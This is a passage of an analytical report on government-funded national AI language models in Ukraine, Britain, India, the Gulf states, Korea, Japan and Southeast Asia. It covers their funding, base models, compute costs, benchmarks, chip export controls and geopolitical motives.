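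The list, which the ministry published in August 2026, may be as useful as the models. Developers had mostly tested Ukrainian with machine-translated questions, which hid unnatural phrases and words borrowed from Russian. The new tests include Ukrainian school-leaving exams. In a similar project by the European Commission's translation department, professional translators and students translated over 1,000 exam questions without starting from a machine translation, Slator reports. The first release covers 16 of the EU's 24 official languages. A country can use such tests to check its own models and those of any supplier.

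### Syaivo, Ukraine's wartime model

Ukraine decided to build a national model around the end of 2024, in the third year of the full-scale war. Officials wanted it to help the government make decisions faster, to improve public services and to understand Ukrainian law, history and the war. According to *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (Ekonomichna Pravda, 2026), waiting for peace would have left the country too far behind. The name Syaivo, which means "radiance", won a vote in Diia, the government's services app.

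In June 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry signed an agreement with Kyivstar, a private mobile operator, to build a sovereign language model. Kyivstar builds the model, hires the team and pays for it, while the ministry coordinates experts, helps prepare data and sets ethical rules. It is unusual for a state to depend on a company in this way for a sovereign model. The plan is for Kyivstar to hand the project to the state, which would then publish the basic version and the Ukrainian datasets.

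The partners are adapting Gemma, Google's open-weight model, and never planned to pretrain from scratch. *Український ШІ «Сяйво» знову відкладають* (2026) describes a switch to Gemma 4, while InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (August 2026) names Gemma 3. The small trial model may have used the older version and the large one the newer. Either way, Google released a stronger base model while the team was still working, a problem that any slow adaptation project will face.

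The launch has slipped three times so far:

| Date promised | What was to happen |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | First version |
| End of spring 2026 | Open testing |
| Mid-November 2026 | Development complete |
| End of December 2026 | Test version complete |
| January 2027 | Public access to the test version |

The last two rows belong to one plan, which the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, described in August (Ekonomichna Pravda, *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027 року*, 2026).

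The team had underestimated the work. Before paying for the larger model, it trained one with 4 billion parameters to practise every step, from data preparation to testing. That small model reached closed testing only in June 2026, according to Glavcom's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026). Staffing problems added to the delay.

Text is the other bottleneck. The team is collecting material from about 90 state bodies, universities and media. The state archives alone have supplied over 10 terabytes, but some of it is still on paper, and scans contain far less text than their file size suggests. On 9 November, InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reported a call for volunteers to compare machine-read pages with the scans and correct them. That work is unfinished and the test version is due in a few weeks,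 so another delay would not be surprising.

Syaivo will also have to beat the model it starts from, Gemma 4, which is among the leaders on the ministry's own list even without modification. Closed models may be better still. Claude Opus came first in a blogger's test of Ukrainian in November, published as Kompyuternoye Obozreniye's *Opus очолив рейтинг моделей за знанням української* (2026).

Ukraine wants control over its models as well as quality. In July, weeks after the American order against Anthropic, the ministry said that it would prefer models it can run on its own servers, beyond a supplier's remote control, according to Dzerkalo Tyzhnia's *Мінцифри обиратиме моделі штучного інтелекту, які працюють на серверах України* (2026), which cites Reuters. The risk of remote control is a strong reason for a country at war to avoid closed services. It is a weaker reason to wait for Syaivo,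 because Gemma 4 and MamayLM can already run on Ukraine's own servers. Syaivo's own contribution will have to come from the archives and from the more than 70 experts checking its language, history, law and science.

### Britain's fund

Britain, which is outside the EU, buys shares in companies instead. The government set up its Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up and can also provide up to 1 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. By July it had invested directly in four companies, which work on computing infrastructure, self-learning AI, drug discovery and new materials.

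None of the four companies works on language, and Britain has little reason to ask them to, since the best models already work best in English. Britain aims to own part of something other countries will need. If one of these companies became indispensable, Britain would gain leverage that a Ukrainian or Estonian model can't provide. The sums are small for that purpose. Some venture capitalists called the fund a "drop in the ocean" and pointed to high electricity prices, slow grid connections and a shortage of skilled people.

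### What the programmes have changed

Public administrations have so far gained little from the shared EU models. Prelude is unfit for public use until its developers tune it, EUROPA does not exist yet, and Syaivo is unreleased. The clearest cases of public bodies using a European public model are Swiss, such as the Federal Supreme Court's pilot with Apertus.

Europe has reduced its dependence on American clouds for training because EuroHPC's machines are public, but it still imports most of what goes into them. The French company Bull supplied Leonardo, but the machine's processors come from Nvidia and Intel, as Sedlák notes in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi*. Prelude's design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3. EuroLLM's team trained with Nvidia's software and used Chinese and American models to write and grade some of its examples. Domyn distributes some of its earlier models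 through Nvidia.

Using downloaded datasets and published designs carries little risk, because nobody can take them back. Chips carry more, because Europe will need new ones every few years. Running the models after training is another weak point. A supercomputer grant covers training, but a national chatbot needs machines that run all the time, and many ministries would have to rent those from an American cloud company. Smaller models are easier to host. The first Dragon model, developed on EuroHPC machines, has 3.6 billion parameters and runs on standard servers, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*.

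### One large model or many small ones

The case against Europe's approach is that it spreads scarce money and engineers across too many projects. EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM, Apertus and Domyn have each pretrained general models, often from similar web text and for many of the same languages, and none of these models is near the frontier. The Commission seems to have accepted part of this criticism when it went from choosing four winners to choosing one.

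Merging the three projects would have given one team only slightly more computing power than the Swiss had alone. At six operations per parameter per token, EuroLLM-22B and Prelude each took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations to pretrain, together about a sixth of what Apertus used. Apertus still trailed American and Chinese models that used similar amounts of computing power. A merged team might have gained more from pooling its experienced engineers, but large consortia are slow, and Hajič himself describes building a model in one as a challenging task.

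Supporters of having several open models see them as something anyone can build on. André Martins, a professor in Lisbon who works on EuroLLM, hopes it becomes a "flywheel for innovation". The University of Edinburgh presents EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and Apertus as parts of a shared response to the risk that foreign companies limit access to their models. Having several projects also protects Europe if one fails, which matters because EUROPA depends on a single company and one year of computing time.

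The case for running many separate projects is much stronger for adapting models than for pretraining them. Europe probably doesn't need four teams filtering the same English web pages, but it does need people in Kyiv, Sofia and Riga who can collect local text, adapt the best open model that year and test the result. The computing for that work costs tens of thousands of dollars, not millions.

The European Union had influence over AI rules before any of these models existed, so the models do not explain that influence. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, the year before OpenEuroLLM began work.

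## India and the Gulf states

India has 22 constitutionally recognised languages, nearly a billion people of working age, and few AI chips for its size. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar share one written language and have far fewer people, but they can pay for very large data centres and have cheap energy to run them. American companies want India's customers and the Gulf's electricity and capital. India and the Gulf states have both spent public money on models for their own languages, so it is possible to check whether those models benefited them.

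### The IndiaAI Mission

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 to fund chips, data, skills and start-ups as well as models. The budget is ₹10,372 crore, about $1.1 billion, over five years. Kim (2026), in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, reports that the mission received 506 proposals for models and had chosen 20 by August 2026. Its shared pool of computing power had passed 45,000 chips by June. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) counts 12 developers behind the 20 projects, some of which are small models for a single sector. The main language models released this year are:

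| Model | Developer | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and 105B (February) | Sarvam | 30 and 105 billion | Indian languages and English |
| EKA-1 (November) | Soket AI | 26 billion | over 100, with most attention to 22 Indian ones |
| Dhr 2B and 5B (November) | ZenteiQ | 2 and 5 billion | English and 10 Indian languages |
| Chariot-1 (November) | Chariot | three sizes | Indian languages and English |

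Sarvam, founded in Bengaluru in 2023, is the best known of these companies. In 2025 it adapted an open-weight model from Mistral, but it trained both of its 2026 models from scratch. The larger one uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company plans to offer a far larger model at about a fifth of global rivals' prices. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has also released several models for Indian languages.

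Soket AI, the maker of EKA-1, has about 20 employees. According to Kim, it struggled to raise money because private investors preferred companies that build applications on existing models. The Indian government has supplied $21 million of a $27 million investment round. Most of that is a year's use of 1,536 Nvidia chips, worth $17.6 million. The government can convert 60% of its support into shares, and the rest is a grant.

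Soket's published costs for EKA-1 are plausible. The company trained the model on 7.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $2.2 million, which is consistent with the $2 million to $3 million that Soket reports for the final run. Research and development cost $10 million to $12 million in total. A year with 1,536 chips provides 13.5 million GPU-hours, which leaves ample computing time for the 120-billion-parameter model that the company plans for early 2027.

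### Models for Indian scripts

Chariot has worked on the problem of the extra tokens that Indian-language text requires. Most Indian scripts descend from one ancient script, Brahmi, and have letters for much the same sounds. The word *vidya*, "knowledge", is nearly identical in Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, but the three spellings have no character in common. An ordinary tokeniser treats them as unrelated, which wastes tokens and makes it harder for a model to apply what it learned in Hindi to the other languages.

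Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports the company's claim that this uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser. Chariot also reports scores 5–8% higher on Indian languages with the same computing power. How much a ministry would save depends on which OpenAI tokeniser it compares against, because the newer ones already split Indian scripts into far fewer pieces than the older ones did. IndicShift is open source, so foreign developers can use it.

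The Chariot-1 suite also includes a model that reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages. Speech matters in India because many people there would rather talk to a phone than type on it. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan argues for voice-first systems in Indian languages in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026) reports that ZenteiQ's Dhr models can run on a phone without an internet connection. That would help a health worker in a village without a signal, where even a better cloud-based chatbot would not work.

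### How good the Indian models are

An unnamed official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. He named no test, so the figure could mean very different things. If it meant 80% of the frontier score on MILU, an exam benchmark for Indian languages on which Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%, the Indian model would answer about 74% of the questions correctly and make nearly four times as many mistakes as Claude Fable 5.1.

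The other results quoted for the new models come from their developers, and most compare a model with its developer's earlier design. MILU is public, so an outside team could cheaply settle the question by running all the downloadable Indian models on it.

In early 2026, the best American models already scored within two or three points of their English results across MILU's ten Indian languages, so a general Indian model has little room to outperform them there. It has more room in languages that MILU leaves out, such as Santali and Bodo, which are also constitutionally recognised but have much less text than Hindi. EKA-1's training covered all 22 recognised languages. The most useful test would measure how well it learned the smaller ones, which would matter more to their speakers than another point in Hindi.

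### Steering the state towards Indian models

According to Business Standard, the central government is likely to push for Indian AI in state-run critical sectors, especially defence and aerospace. It may ask some central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models altogether. It has also asked defence bodies, which are building systems cut off from outside networks, to review how they could use the mission's models.

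Language has little to do with this plan. Much of India's defence and aerospace work is done in English, the language foreign models handle best, and EKA-1 is mainly for mathematics, coding and reasoning. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics ministry, praised the new models for running in isolated systems. News of the plan came five months after the US government cut off all foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Indian air force planners would have good reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off.

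Such a department would accept lower quality now to protect against a larger loss later. This makes sense for missile maintenance records, but less sense for a tax office translating leaflets, where any of several suppliers would do and a short interruption is harmless. If the rule covers whole departments instead of particular tasks, many offices will accept lower quality for protection they don't need.

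The preference could still help Indian developers. Soket hopes to sell to defence, finance and cybersecurity customers who worry about foreign models, and a guaranteed buyer would give it money that private investors were reluctant to risk. Srinath Sridharan and Anand Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that this kind of support is too narrow because India backs selected companies without building the wider industry those companies depend on.

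### Chinese models on Indian servers

In the same month, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers use many models through one API, including open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Bloomberg's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes how this angered people because Sarvam is one of the main advocates of Indian independence in AI. Raghavan had warned in the same week that reliance on foreign models could make India a "digital colony".

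Part of the dispute was about public money, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Sarvam's other founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that Token Factory runs on privately funded chips, and that the company had used its subsidised chips to train its own models until the allocation ended in March. On 25 November, Krishnan said he saw no contradiction between the two activities and no misuse of state support.

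Sarvam has a reasonable case on control, because the Chinese models run on machines in India, beyond their developers' reach. But an Indian ministry that used them would also get whatever they had learned about India's border with China. Commercially, the offer is less comfortable for the IndiaAI Mission, because Sarvam evidently expected customers to want the Chinese models even though it offered its own.

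### Foreign chips and the Pax Silica alliance

India develops its own language models but relies on American companies for the hardware. Soket trained EKA-1 on Nvidia chips, and ZenteiQ trained Dhr on Google's chips in Google's cloud. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the engineering group Larsen & Toubro announced a large computing centre with Nvidia, and AMD agreed to supply up to 200 megawatts of capacity with the Indian company TCS. OpenAI will be the first customer of TCS's data centre business.

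*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists pledges of $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion within two years. Spread evenly, the two pledges come to about $50 billion in that time, so most of the expected money would have to come from other sources or arrive later. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before.

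During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure the supply of semiconductors and advanced manufacturing among friendly states and to counter China in AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, as well as the UAE and Qatar, which joined a month before India. Nolan reads India's entry as a sign of warmer relations with the United States after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil.

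Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country, and that a sovereign state should adopt the best technology, by which he meant American technology, and build on it. India has accepted part of this offer but is also funding its own models in case the terms change. Joining a bloc formed against China brings India closer to the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, though India's leading AI company now sells Chinese models. India offers the alliance a large market, engineers and a long border with China, and better AI in Tamil would not add to these strengths.

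### Arabic models

The Gulf states began earlier than India. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon in 2023 and followed it in September with a version of 180 billion parameters, one of the largest open-weight models of its time. The main Gulf models started from quite different places:

| Model | Country | First release | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | UAE | 2023 | From scratch, mostly on English text |
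| Jais | UAE | 2023 | From scratch, with less than a third of the text in Arabic; some later versions from Meta's Llama 2 |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | 2024 | Llama 2 for several versions, from scratch for others |
| Fanar | Qatar | 2024 | Google's Gemma 2 for one version, from scratch for another |
| K2 Think | UAE | 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |

Even rich states found that continued pretraining of a foreign model often made sense. The first Falcon models were made in Abu Dhabi but not for Arabic, and their developer trained the largest one on Amazon's cloud. K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi's AI university and the technology group G42, is mainly for mathematics and reasoning. The makers of Jais, ALLaM and Fanar, by contrast, set out to serve Arabic speakers.

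*ArabicMMLU* (2024) tested models on more than 14,000 school-exam questions from Arab countries. GPT-4 answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 62.3% for the best Arabic-centred model, a 30-billion-parameter Jais. Falcon scored below 50%. GPT-4 was probably many times larger, but a ministry choosing a chatbot would care about accuracy rather than size.

Gulf developers have improved their models since then. The developer of Falcon-H1-Arabic reports that its largest version, with 34 billion parameters, outscored Meta and Alibaba models with twice as many parameters on a collection of Arabic tests. Frontier models have improved too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored on average only about 2.5 points lower than in English across 29 better-served languages, including Arabic.

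All these tests use standard written Arabic, but much of the everyday speech of Riyadh, Cairo and Casablanca never appears online as text. A Gulf developer could do better than a global one by recording and transcribing calls to clinics and government offices. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, has the money to do this. Chatham House describes the company as an attempt to gain independence from both American and Chinese AI through Arabic models. It also notes that Huawei's cloud supports Saudi government services, so that independence has limits.

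### Chips and data centres in the Gulf

The spending on Arabic models is tiny beside the spending on computing power. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a joint campus with the United States that would be the largest outside America. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the main projects:

| Project | Planned size | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
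| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | G42 and American partners |
| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | 1 gigawatt | G42, OpenAI, Nvidia and others |
| Saudi data centre for xAI | 500 megawatts | Humain, xAI |
| First phases of Humain's programme with Nvidia | up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | Humain, Nvidia |

Going by Humain's figures, each chip needs about 3 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Stargate UAE would hold over 300,000 chips, about seven times as many as the IndiaAI Mission's pool, and they would be newer. Its first 200 megawatts should start operating this year.

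No Arabic model needs anything like this much computing capacity. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to both G42 and Humain. Even if these were no faster than the chips used to train the Swiss model Apertus, 35,000 of them could repeat its final training run in about a week. The rest of the capacity is for customers, many of them abroad. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

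### The conditions

The US government decides how many AI chips Gulf companies can buy. On the day Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, it received US permission for a small fraction of them.

On 10 July 2026, the United States made it much easier for the UAE to import advanced AI chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and two Emirati companies import them without a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the companies as G42 and Core42. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the exemption also covers American companies operating in the country, including Amazon, Apple and xAI. Everyone else, including state-owned companies, still needs a licence, although the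 US government has promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

G42 and Core42 will lose this access and have to apply again unless they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or setting up an American parent company. G42 is considering selling shares to American investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states.

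The condition is remarkable for a country that wants sovereign AI, because the UAE's national champion may have to stop being an Emirati company to keep buying chips. American critics worry instead that the UAE is getting too much. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes their fear that Chinese firms could end up renting the capacity. The rule requires approval of every end user, but remote use is harder to police than a shipment of chips. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

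Relaxed chip controls can also tighten again. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November has strengthened the case of members of Congress who want stricter controls. Hancock's sources expect existing Gulf contracts to survive because they rest on agreements between governments, but think there may be closer checks and fewer new deals.

Geography and energy also limit the UAE's AI plans. The country will replace its planned single data centre campus with smaller, hardened sites because Iran named it as a target, according to a Reuters report relayed in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). At full capacity, the planned campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Dispersing the system would make it harder to destroy but would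 not reduce the power it needs.

### The heaviest users of AI

The UAE also has the highest measured rate of AI use in the world, at 73.3% of working-age people. Arabic models probably contributed little to this, because nearly nine in ten residents are foreign nationals, English is the common language of business, and most of the population can use a global chatbot in a language it handles well.

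Despite its high rate of AI use, the UAE is a small market, with perhaps 6 or 7 million users compared with India's roughly 140 million in early 2025. Anthropic said in February that India had become its second-largest market. The UAE's investment funds make up for its small number of users. OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use, and Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

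### Whether better language models helped

In the Gulf, the order of events suggests that progress in Arabic-language AI did not secure access to advanced chips. Falcon and Jais were both available by the autumn of 2023, when the UAE could claim the strongest Arabic-centred model in the world. That October, the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It relaxed them only after the investment agreements of 2025 and, for the UAE, the war with Iran.

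The July rule cites military cooperation against Iran, trade, Emirati controls on re-exports and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as its reasons. Nothing in it concerns Arabic or Emirati models. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chips as a reward for help against Iran. The official reasons may be incomplete, and Falcon may have persuaded some American companies that Abu Dhabi had engineers worth working with, but that reputation would not depend on the model's language.

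India's case is less clear because its leverage comes from its number of users, which language quality can affect. Nearly all the improvement that ordinary users have seen in Hindi or Bengali came from American companies trying to win customers. If better language quality made India more valuable as a market, most of that gain came from foreign models, and the same improvement made Indians more dependent on them. India already had a large market before Sarvam released its 2026 models, and it joined Pax Silica two days after Sarvam announced them, too soon for the models to have shaped the negotiations.

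Domestic models may still help India bargain, because a government can more easily refuse a provider's terms if it has a fallback such as EKA-1 or a hosted Chinese model. The fallback has to do a ministry's work well and run on machines the state controls, and defence work is mostly in English. The strongest argument for models in Santali or spoken Gulf Arabic is that they would serve the people who speak those languages.

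India and the UAE also differ in how easily they could lose what they have gained. Nobody can take away India's users, though they would be slow to comply if the Indian government told them to stop using ChatGPT. The UAE's position depends on chips that another government licenses. If G42 becomes an American company in April, its machines will stay in the UAE, but the company will be bound by US law.

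## East and Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America

South Korea and Japan remain interested in national models even though the best foreign models now do very well on exams in Korean and Japanese, which suggests that poor language quality is not the main reason for building them. On 2 December 2026, Korea's parliament passed a budget that gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won (about $7.1 billion) for AI (Kim, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*). Japan has promised up to $6.2 billion for a single domestic model.

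Few countries in Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America can spend on that scale. Many of them share languages, or at least the problem that AI works poorly in their languages, and some have tried to work on it together.

### South Korea's contest

In 2025 Korea's science ministry started a contest to build foundation models (general models that other developers can adapt) without relying on foreign ones, and supplied the teams with chips. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, the plan was to cut five teams to four, then three, then two, in rounds of about six months. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, says the contest aims to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence. Of these three kinds of dependence, only the cultural one has much to do with language.

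Instead, the ministry eliminated two teams in the first round, in January 2026, and recruited a new one, Motif Technologies. Four teams competed in the second round, which ended in August. The ministry had asked the testing firm Artificial Analysis to score their models on its index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and other skills, but no test of Korean.

| Team | Model | Index score | Result of the round |
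|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X-K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Motif's model scored highest on the index but was eliminated because the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about 4. Ahn reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (2026) that the ministry said Motif had scored lower on its model's usability. Artificial Analysis found no sign that any team had trained its model specifically to score well on the test.

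Korean was a small formal part of the scoring. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (Seo, 2026) lists it as one of seven areas in a state benchmark worth 15 points, or about 2 points in 100 if the areas had equal weight. The teams averaged 13.05 and the best scored 13.4, so the benchmark hardly separated them. Language must also have affected the 25 points that users awarded, since 185 members of the public and 49 heads of AI start-ups presumably tried the models in Korean. Still, good Korean seems to have been more an entry requirement than the quality the ministry was looking for.

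### How Korean is a Korean model?

The most heated dispute in the contest was over foreign components. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest scores, and Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Naver Cloud had scored well enough to advance, but its model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including the weights Alibaba had trained. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process. The ministry ruled that the model failed its standard of independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds, according to Venture Square.

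SemiAnalysis notes in Naver's defence that the encoders are separate networks from the language model. Qwen's weights are also open, so Alibaba could not have taken the encoders back, and Naver could have run, inspected and changed them. Naver's entry would have qualified under the definition of a sovereign model used here, as would adapted models such as Ukraine's Syaivo, which could not have entered the Korean contest.

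The ministry's rule makes sense if the aim is to have Korean engineers who can build every part themselves, since a team that borrows a trained encoder has not shown that it can make one. The rule is harder to defend as protection against being cut off from foreign technology, because all the teams depend on imported Nvidia chips, which are far more difficult to replace than an encoder.

Other teams faced similar suspicions. Around New Year, the head of another start-up accused Upstage of copying a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, then apologised after Upstage opened its training records. The ministry gave more weight to independence and usefulness in the second round, and had its outside experts check each model against a minimum standard of independence. The same ministry still chose Naver's consortium over SK Telecom's in September to build a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times,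 2026).

### Korea's move to frontier models

The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 chips for six months, worth some 40 billion won ($30 million). By October the government had decided that this was far too little. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, announced a separate "Frontier AI" programme with about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, which he wants private investors to match. The older contest will continue and choose its final two teams early in 2027. Ryu justified the new programme by saying that the model is to be an asset for national security and strategy, and did not mention the Korean language (Ahn, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*).

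According to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (Seo, 2026), the ministry's draft budget sets aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips, 800 billion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, and 25 billion for researchers. These total almost exactly the 4.7 trillion that Ryu described, so they are probably the same money.

Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete with American companies on equal terms and aims for a model comparable to the best Chinese open ones. Korean companies can already download those, and many do. Seo reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September that the continued use of Chinese open-weight models in Korean workplaces had to be taken seriously. If the programme succeeds, Korea will have spent billions of dollars on roughly the quality it could have had for free, but no other government will decide whether there is a next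 version. China's draft export controls, published two weeks after Ryu spoke, strengthened the case for a Korean model.

Finding users may be harder than training the model. The budget includes 250 billion won for a free chatbot and agents that run on Korean models and could serve 10 million people a day. Kim reports that industry also wants the government to buy Korean models.

### Japan's model for robots

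Japan's government will give a consortium led by SoftBank up to 1 trillion yen over five years, starting with 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) in fiscal 2026. The rest depends on progress. The government aims to rely less on American and Chinese AI and to strengthen Japanese manufacturing, according to Chen (2026) in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*.

The consortium's company, Noetra, has 44 investors, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at its core. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out the schedule:

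| Fiscal year | Planned model |
|---|---|
| From 2026 | Reasoning model with advanced Japanese |
| By 2028 | Model that also handles images, video and sound |
| By 2030 | Model that understands physical space, for use in the real world |

Japan's planned sovereign AI model starts with Japanese, as a foundation for machines that can move around a factory. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040. A good Japanese chatbot from OpenAI does not meet that need, and Honda would have reasons not to send its production-line data to an American company. Noetra still plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which will not start running until June 2028, when today's comparisons between models will mean little.

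GENIAC, an older Japanese programme, has spread its support more widely since February 2024. In June 2026 it chose 16 more projects to receive computing power.

### What the two programmes say about motive

Demand for national models has continued even as the language gap has narrowed. Models improved markedly in Japanese, Korean and many other languages between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Over the same period, the number of state-backed projects worldwide to train a model from scratch more than doubled to 21, according to figures from the American think tank CNAS that Kim cites. CNAS attributes the growth to governments' fear of losing access to foreign AI, although most states still adapt foreign open models because of the cost.

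Some of the demand could still be about language in a broader sense, because a model can score well on exams and lack local knowledge. A Korean official has a fair complaint if a foreign model writes fluent Korean but gets Korean administrative law wrong. But Korea and Japan could fix that with continued pretraining, which costs thousands of times less than the programmes they have chosen. They spend the most on chips, and their officials talk about security, industry and robots.

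Korea and Japan are also rich, with large electronics industries that gain from this spending. Their example shows that some governments want their own models even when foreign ones work well in the national language, but not what Cambodia's government would do if its citizens had an excellent Khmer chatbot. Cambodia might well spend the money on something else.

### SEA-LION, a regional model that Singapore pays for

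SEA-LION is the best-known attempt to serve several countries with one family of models. AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, has developed it since 2023 as part of a national effort to which the government allocated S$70 million. It covers Filipino, Burmese, Lao, Khmer, Tamil and other languages that, as Lu and colleagues point out, many global models handle poorly. Most of these are not languages of Singapore, whose government works mainly in English.

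The first version was the only one that AI Singapore pretrained from scratch. Since then it has moved from one foreign base to the next:

| Version | Year | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | From scratch, with 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| 3 | 2024–25 | Gemma 2 (Google) and Llama 3.1 (Meta) |
| 4 | 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Apertus (Switzerland) |

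AI Singapore depends on weights that others publish, but its position is fairly secure. If Meta stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could switch to Alibaba's or to those of the Swiss model Apertus, and reuse its own text and tests. It would be hurt much more if American and Chinese companies all stopped, since Apertus is well behind their models. Google has also worked directly with AI Singapore to collect text in Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Filipino and Burmese for anyone to use.

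Singapore provides most of the money for SEA-LION and makes the decisions, while its neighbours get a free model that they can modify. This is a good deal for Laos, which could not afford its own model, but Laos would have little say if Singapore lost interest. Larger neighbours are also pursuing their own projects. Malaysia has launched a model, ILMU, which Lu and colleagues describe as outperforming global models on Malay benchmarks. Vietnam is combining domestic platforms and its own cloud with technology from Nvidia, Japan's NTT Data and China's Huawei.

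### Indonesia's Sahabat-AI

Indonesian companies have built on shared models. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, a mobile operator, and GoTo, the company behind the Gojek ride-hailing app, launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024 for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. For the 9-billion-parameter version, GoTo and AI Singapore continued the pretraining of a SEA-LION model, which AI Singapore had adapted from Google's Gemma 2. The Indonesian developers therefore started with a model already trained on a good deal of Southeast Asian text. A 70-billion-parameter version followed in 2025.

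The developers also tuned the first models on about 448,000 pairs of instructions and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese and 98,000 in Sundanese. Assuming only 50 tokens a pair, the Javanese examples total 4.8 million tokens, eight times the amount of Javanese in mC4, a multilingual collection of web text. The web offers so little Javanese that a determined company can add substantially to the supply in a few months.

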